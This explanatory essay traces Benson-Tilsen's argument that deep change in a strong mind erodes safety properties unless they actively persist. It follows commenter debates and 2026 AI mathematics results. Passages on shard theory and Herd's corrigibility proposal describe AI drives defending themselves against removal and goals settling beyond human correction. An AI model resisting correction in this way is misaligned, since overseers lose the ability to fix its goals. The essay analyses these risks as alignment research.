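3. A lot of deep change brings a lot of strong goal-pursuits, which act on everything in the mind.
4. When strong goal-pursuits act on everything, no property, constraint or set of concepts persists unless it has to.
5. So anyone who wants a property to persist, such as the machine not killing all humans, has to know what kinds of thing can persist under those conditions. Most kinds can't.
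6. The elements that persist and help determine the mind's goals must do so in a way that actively keeps them there.

A reader called Lorxus asked Benson-Tilsen to say more about deep change, and he answered with the example of a Bayesian reasoner, a system that starts with some hypotheses and updates their probabilities as data comes in. Suppose it thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. Five heads in a row are 32 times as likely with the two-headed coin, so the reasoner's probability for that hypothesis rises from 50% to about 97%. Its beliefs have changed a lot, but it still uses the same rule to update them and the same machinery to turn a hypothesis into a prediction. Benson-Tilsen doesn't count this kind of change as deep, because deep change would alter the parts that an observer had taken to be the fixed architecture.

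Benson-Tilsen thinks engineers can't rely on a mind keeping the architecture they gave it, even if they build it as a Bayesian reasoner or an agent with an explicit utility function. In his words, "the agency you can write down is not the true agency". A program written as a Bayesian reasoner might rewrite itself so that the ideas it actually considered were no longer the ones stored under the label "hypotheses", and the label would no longer help anyone understand the system.

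Consistent probabilities are also a good example of something that persists in a mind because it is needed. Suppose a mind gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance. It would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It would spend $1.20 and collect exactly $1 whatever the weather. Almost any goal is easier to achieve without such losses, so a mind pursuing almost any goal would tend to correct the mistake. A rule against killing people has no similar protection, because it helps with some goals and hinders others.

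Thomas Kwa replied that the argument, especially steps 2 and 3, was not clear enough to engage with or analyse. Benson-Tilsen answered that it was a quick take and that his blog had more detailed explanations, though not organised around this point. The blog does discuss deep change at length, in essays from January 2023. Its support for the claim that deep change brings strong goal-pursuits is weaker, and consists mainly of the arguments about agency that he was unsure of himself.

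Step 3 is also the step the argument depends on most. Deep change alone can leave unprotected features intact. The grammar of English has changed deeply over a thousand years, with hardly anyone trying to change it, and many features have survived because nothing disturbed them. People could probably keep a mind safe through that sort of change by checking it regularly and repairing what had drifted. Goal-pursuits are different because they act against whatever is in their way, including the repairs, and step 4 is false without them.

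### Would a strong mind keep rebuilding itself?

Lorxus found it hard to believe that an extremely capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up, with few of its main features lasting. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had no idea what happens in the limit, but guessed that whatever determines the mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important senses. He mainly claimed that the parts people now regard as core architecture would be overturned, and he expected this "pretty soon, with high likelihood".

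He also accepted that all minds are subject to some constraints, but he doubted that anyone knows how to use them. For example, people can learn things while sitting with their eyes closed, by working out the consequences of what they already know, even though it seems obvious that you can't gain information that way. He thought the constraints on goals were even less well understood than those on probability.

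His concession about ultimate effects changes the danger. The mind's goals would shift for a time and then settle rather than drift forever, and after that people might be unable to correct them. Much therefore depends on whether the goals settle while people can still examine and change the mind.

Shard theory holds that a mind's values consist of many separate drives, or "shards", which it picks up during training. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* summarises the theory's argument that reflective stability comes by default, so goals would settle by themselves. A shard that wants paperclips has a reason to stop the mind from removing it, since its removal would mean fewer paperclips. This is consistent with steps 3 and 4, because a drive that defends itself is the kind of thing that persists under pressure. But the drives that persist may not be the ones developers wanted. A drive can also defend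 itself badly if the mind doesn't foresee how a new idea will change what the drive leads it to do.

Jan Kulveit responded that a solution probably requires a theory of hierarchical agency, which deals with agents made of smaller agents. Benson-Tilsen guessed that this would dodge the problem. He compared it to explaining how a car goes by saying that each of its wheels contains a smaller car. Kulveit mostly accepted that objection, but he pointed to very general pressures that divide cognitive systems into parts. Connections use resources, so related computations end up close together. Making a single mind bigger also usually brings diminishing returns, so specialised minds that trade do better. He argued that if cells could grow efficiently without limit, there would be no multicellular organisms.

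Kulveit's point bears on the claim that strong goal-pursuits act on "everything". If connections between parts of a mind take a lot of resources, a goal in one part might have little influence on another, and some features could last because changing them would take more effort than it was worth. Step 4 would then be too strong as stated. Developers still couldn't rely on this much, because the mind would be divided wherever that made it efficient, and a safety constraint that got in the way of something valuable would still be worth removing.

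Seth Herd agreed with the argument and said he had tried to make the same point. He added that continued learning alone may change an AI's goals, for example if the AI decides that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds too. He thinks the obvious solution is for humans to stay in charge of how the AI updates its goals and beliefs. The AI would have to be corrigible (accept correction) or follow instructions. Herd called this approach viable and said that researchers who work on aligning present-day systems often assume it without saying so.

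This proposal requires less than a complete understanding of the mind. If an AI reliably wanted to be corrected and wanted nothing that conflicted with this, it would be close to the agent that wants only X, and people could leave much of its thinking unexamined. But its willingness to accept correction would have to persist while the rest of the mind changed. People would also need to be able to recognise an update. If Benson-Tilsen is right that using an idea and extending it are often the same activity, many changes to the AI's goals would happen during ordinary work, with no separate moment at which it could ask for approval.

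## May 2024 to December 2026: Whether the argument applies to today's AI systems

Benson-Tilsen's exemption for the AI systems of early 2023 relied on a trained model being a fixed function, which gives the same next-word probabilities for the same text however much it is used. In July 2023 he wrote in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that such models have "fixed, partial concepts". A model can combine its concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, but the concepts don't grow or change to fit a new context the way human concepts do.

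### What stays fixed after training

The exemption still fits the weights of most deployed models, which don't change during use, but it fits the systems around them less well. Many products now save notes from one session and feed them to the model in the next, so a model with fixed weights can build on whatever earlier work it can put into text. An endosystemic discovery, such as a useful lemma, is easy to write down, but diasystemic novelty is harder because it consists of small shifts in how the model uses everything else.

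AI systems also help make their successors. In Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests discard the bad ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to speed up part of the computation behind Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. After a model's training ends, it can still contribute discoveries to the next model. To stop the larger process, the company would have to stop the research too. People can still do that, but it is a much bigger decision than ending a training run.

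Benson-Tilsen didn't think continual training would be enough for a strong mind, though. In 2023 he predicted that a language model whose training never stopped would still not pick up new analogies quickly, create new concepts quickly or rework its old ones. Models need far more data than people do, and he thought they mostly gain what is already in the data. So his exemption depended both on developers being able to stop training and on the claim that these systems lack a strong mind's source of creativity.

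### Whether language models can teach us about minds

In 2024 he argued about this with commenters who were more hopeful about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. He had called existing attempts to identify a network's ontology "pretty useless", because they look for things researchers already recognise and don't try to deal with Doppelgängers or diasystemic novelty.

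One commenter replied that the field was moving towards these problems. Doppelgängers were already a common criticism of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into separate features. Researchers who follow a network through training, especially through sudden changes, would encounter diasystemic novelty. Those who study in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, would encounter creativity.

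Benson-Tilsen agreed that some of this made sense, but he took it as a promise to work on the hard problems later. Even if researchers had real minds to study, he expected them to get some easy results and then need new methods, which would increasingly resemble reflection on their own thinking. He thought that approach would fail once a mind they were studying had concepts no human had. He also didn't accept that language models were minds.

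Another commenter said this was like deciding which part of a mountain is hard before reaching base camp, since basic research often becomes useful in unexpected ways. The commenter's example was dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders. It led to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because engineers had amplified one of the model's features. This is a good example of early research leading to later progress, but the feature represented something people already understood, and Benson-Tilsen was worried about features nobody would know how to label.

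The same commenter proposed an experiment on diasystemic novelty using two styles of programming. Researchers would train a model on simple tasks in both styles, then on a complex task in only one, and see whether it could do the complex task in the other. Benson-Tilsen thought this was about how well abilities generalise, and suggested a different test. A mind with no explicit understanding of Bayesian reasoning would spend its time gambling or predicting simple physical systems, and rough habits of weighing probabilities should develop in many parts of it. An interpreter who can see only some of those parts, or only some periods, would have to notice that Bayesian reasoning is developing before the mind makes it explicit.

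He called this "easy mode" if the interpreter already understands Bayesian reasoning. He didn't necessarily recommend the study, since he prefers theory, but it is probably the most practical experiment to come out of his argument. Researchers could try it on an ordinary network, whether or not they think the network is a mind. If they failed even when they knew what to look for, that would be good evidence for his pessimism.

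### Whether AI systems arrive at the same concepts as people

Capable AI systems would be easier to interpret if they tended to settle on the same concepts because those concepts fit the world. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which one agent's concept must have a translation into another's. Huh, Cheung and colleagues found some experimental support in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which compared vision models with language models on captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, they identified which other pictures the vision model treated as most similar and which other captions the language model treated as most similar, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap grew as the language models got better.

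The agreement score reached only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. Both kinds of model had learned from things that people chose to photograph or write about, so the result is weak evidence about concepts that nobody has yet. Even perfect convergence would mean only that humans would eventually reach an AI's concepts. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play still had to learn its ideas, and they were learning from a fixed program.

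### Originary ideas and the debate with Abram Demski

By 2025 the disagreement was mostly about whether AI systems create anything in the relevant sense. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue published that July, Benson-Tilsen and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski debated how soon AGI might come. Benson-Tilsen distinguished ideas that a mind copies from "originary" ideas, which it arrives at by itself. An originary idea may be old. For example, people have had chairs for thousands of years, but children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and then attach the word "chair" to it. Benson-Tilsen said language models and image generators don't learn this way.

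Benson-Tilsen pointed to today's AI systems' poor results on truly novel tasks and their need for huge amounts of data. Demski accepted both observations. When he used a model like a textbook, he could have a long conversation with it about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and find no mistakes. When he asked about something slightly new, it made basic errors, and its proofs of new theorems often assumed what they were supposed to prove. But Demski suspected that training was partly to blame, because it rewards a model for giving people the proof they ask for and not for admitting that it can't find one.

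Demski's main reply was that developers had already changed their training methods twice, and each change had raised the limit on what a model could learn:

- A model that imitates human text is limited by what people can write.
- A model that learns from human ratings is limited by what people can recognise as good, which is more than they can produce.
- A model that learns from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, is limited only by what developers can test.

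He also took up a suggestion from someone at an earlier live debate that models might approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people collectively know, including much that nobody has noticed. If one specialist has proved that A implies B and another has proved that B implies C, then "A implies C" is in the closure even if the two have never met. Demski added an "inductive closure", which also includes patterns that could be inferred from that knowledge. He cited an experiment in which language models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write its code.

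Benson-Tilsen said the experiment showed a model attaching a name to elements it already had, which wasn't the important part. He was also unimpressed by the BabyLM Challenge, where researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. Demski reported that some of them reached the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and Benson-Tilsen asked whether that didn't just mean they did much worse than current ones. Demski was arguing only that networks incapable of learning efficiently shouldn't have reached even GPT-2's level, and he noted that the challenge had small budgets. That fairly answers the claim that the networks can't learn efficiently, but it doesn't show that they can form concepts as people do.

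Benson-Tilsen's better argument was that the training data leaves out most of the process of discovery. Mathematicians publish their results, but few describe how they found them, and the false starts and half-ideas that a thinker drops after a second don't appear in print. A model that imitates the literature therefore has little chance to learn that process. Training on checkable problems partly gets around this, because the model produces its own false starts and developers reward the attempts that work. Demski expected that such a model would eventually have to invent new abstractions to keep improving.

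He also worried that "creativity" would become a name for whatever AI couldn't do yet, and he thought AI might not need much of it. If a model could combine every published idea about AI and quickly turn the combinations into working code, human researchers could use it to make the next breakthroughs. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this could speed up research, but he doubted that it would more than double the speed of the work that matters, because that work needs ideas of a kind most people never have even once. He put the chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%. Demski's final estimate was about 30%, down from 50% earlier.

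### What would have counted as strong evidence

During the dialogue Benson-Tilsen repeated some predictions about the next few years. He said language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, or match current models with 300 times less data (he later thought the figure should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000). They also probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians found as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians.

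The last prediction matters most here because he had separated it from proving theorems. In comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* he said AI would do very impressive things on "highly algebraic" problems, or on the algebraic parts of problems. He thought it would be harder for a system to invent concepts for its material, then treat those concepts as new material and invent more. Elsewhere he called originary production of mathematical concepts a "fairly strong indicator of general intelligence". One or two concepts wouldn't be enough, because a short program could print thousands of definitions by combining known properties, and a few would probably be useful. He would have been amazed, though, if a language model had been the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature.

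Another commenter proposed a more precise test. An AI that had never seen human mathematics would have to solve more than 95% of a set of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, stated in the bare language of set theory. Benson-Tilsen said it would be "really crazy" to see this, because the system would have to reinvent much of the mathematics that people use. He was much less sure about a score of 25%, since some of the problems might be solvable with surprisingly few new concepts.

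He later allowed that AI might form some partial or impoverished concepts, but said he would still be surprised if it formed many good ones. In early 2026, someone asked whether AI solutions to open problems had changed his mind. "Very little / hard to evaluate", he replied, adding that he hadn't assessed the results himself. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians started taking lots of concepts directly from a model's reasoning and using them in further theory, but that even this might turn out to be possible without much progress towards general intelligence. That makes his test less decisive than it had seemed, and Demski's worry about moving goalposts is reasonable here.

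### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians' expectations changed quickly. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known as a sceptic, bet at 3:1 odds in March 2025 that AI would not, by 2030, independently write work comparable to the best few papers of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose. Terence Tao was more reserved in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026). He said that models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and that their successes were scattered among many unreported failures.

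Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a single prompt to get GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Unlike this solution, many early solutions to Erdős's problems turned out to be less original than they looked, the article explained. The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. The conjecture was that adding up 1/(n log n) for every number n in a primitive set of very large numbers can't give a total much above 1.

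The proof relies on the von Mangoldt function, which gives log p for any power of a prime p and zero for every other number. Its values over all the divisors of n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors with nonzero values are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. Divided by log n, the values add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities in a random walk that starts at n and divides by one of these divisors at each step. Every number on the walk divides the numbers before it, so the walk can visit a primitive set at most once, which limits how large the set's total can be.

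Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of their habits and tastes. Since 1935, researchers on the subject had moved early from analysis to probability, while the model kept to the language of analysis. Lichtman called the idea clever but wouldn't call it original. The function was well over a century old. Still, Lichtman, Tao and several colleagues turned the idea into a general method and used it, with more help from AI, to settle other conjectures. Tao said the AI's paper had shown a closer link between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit before.

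This is the clearest case here of AI contributing something like a concept. Mathematicians found the idea interesting and used it in further theory, which was part of what Benson-Tilsen said would surprise him. But it is only one idea, and people did much of the work of figuring out how it could be used.

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to another Erdős conjecture, this one from 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than this would allow. Alon, Bloom and colleagues wrote in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the argument depends crucially on ideas that, at least in retrospect,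 belong to earlier mathematicians. In *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence*, Aschieri quotes Thomas Bloom as very surprised by the result, but a little less so after learning that the construction was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation. Another mathematician quoted there stressed that many excellent researchers had tried and failed to find it.

Both reactions fit Demski's deductive closure rather well. The ingredients were available, but the people who had tried to combine them could not. Combining them is a much bigger achievement than the word suggests, and most human mathematics is probably of this kind too.

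In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had solved ten problems for under $2,000 each. The main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many other problems it had tried at that price. Still, problems stuck for that long probably weren't the easy ones Tao had in mind in April.

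After this, "poor performance on truly novel tasks" is no longer a fair description of AI in mathematics. The models also found these proofs after training, so the claim that nearly all their creativity happens during training looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

The number of solved problems is weaker evidence about new concepts. Discovery can speed up greatly without them, as it has in computer security. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp rise in reported software vulnerabilities, many of which are presumably new examples of familiar kinds of mistake. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were only ever its residue. On that view, AI could prove every open conjecture and leave the main work undone. But a model could have new concepts without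 producing any new understanding in people. Benson-Tilsen would call that ectosystemic novelty for humans, which is what his argument warns about.

Mathematics may also be unusually favourable to AI. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that AI could surpass people in mathematics long before it can do most other jobs, partly because it is so good at the laborious work of converting proofs into a form a computer can check. So these results don't show that AI would be equally creative in a field where nobody can check the answer, but they do make it risky to rely on Benson-Tilsen's exemption. If AI systems begin to produce concepts as fast and as well as human scientists, he will have been wrong about language models, and his argument about strong minds may apply to their successors sooner than he expected.

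### Stopping AGI and making people smarter

Benson-Tilsen's practical advice doesn't depend on AGI being close. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he said that even about a 0.1% chance of killing everyone was atrocious, and that people should "stop immediately and ban AGI". Demski also wanted AGI research to stop, though he disagreed with Benson-Tilsen about almost everything else.

His other main proposal, which is behind the Berkeley Genomics Project, is to make humans more intelligent. He reasoned in 2023 that if alignment is too hard for people today but enhanced people could solve it, getting enhanced people a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. He thought funders neglected such slow projects because each funder chose whatever would help most within ten years, leaving no funding for work that would take thirty. He recommended both proposals again in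 an October 2025 interview.

The second measure needs a lot of time. A child born in 2030 from an edited embryo would be 25 in 2055. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen's rough median date for AGI was 2075, which would leave that person twenty years to work on alignment. If AGI comes in the 2030s, they would still be a child, and only a halt to AGI development could give them time to do the work.
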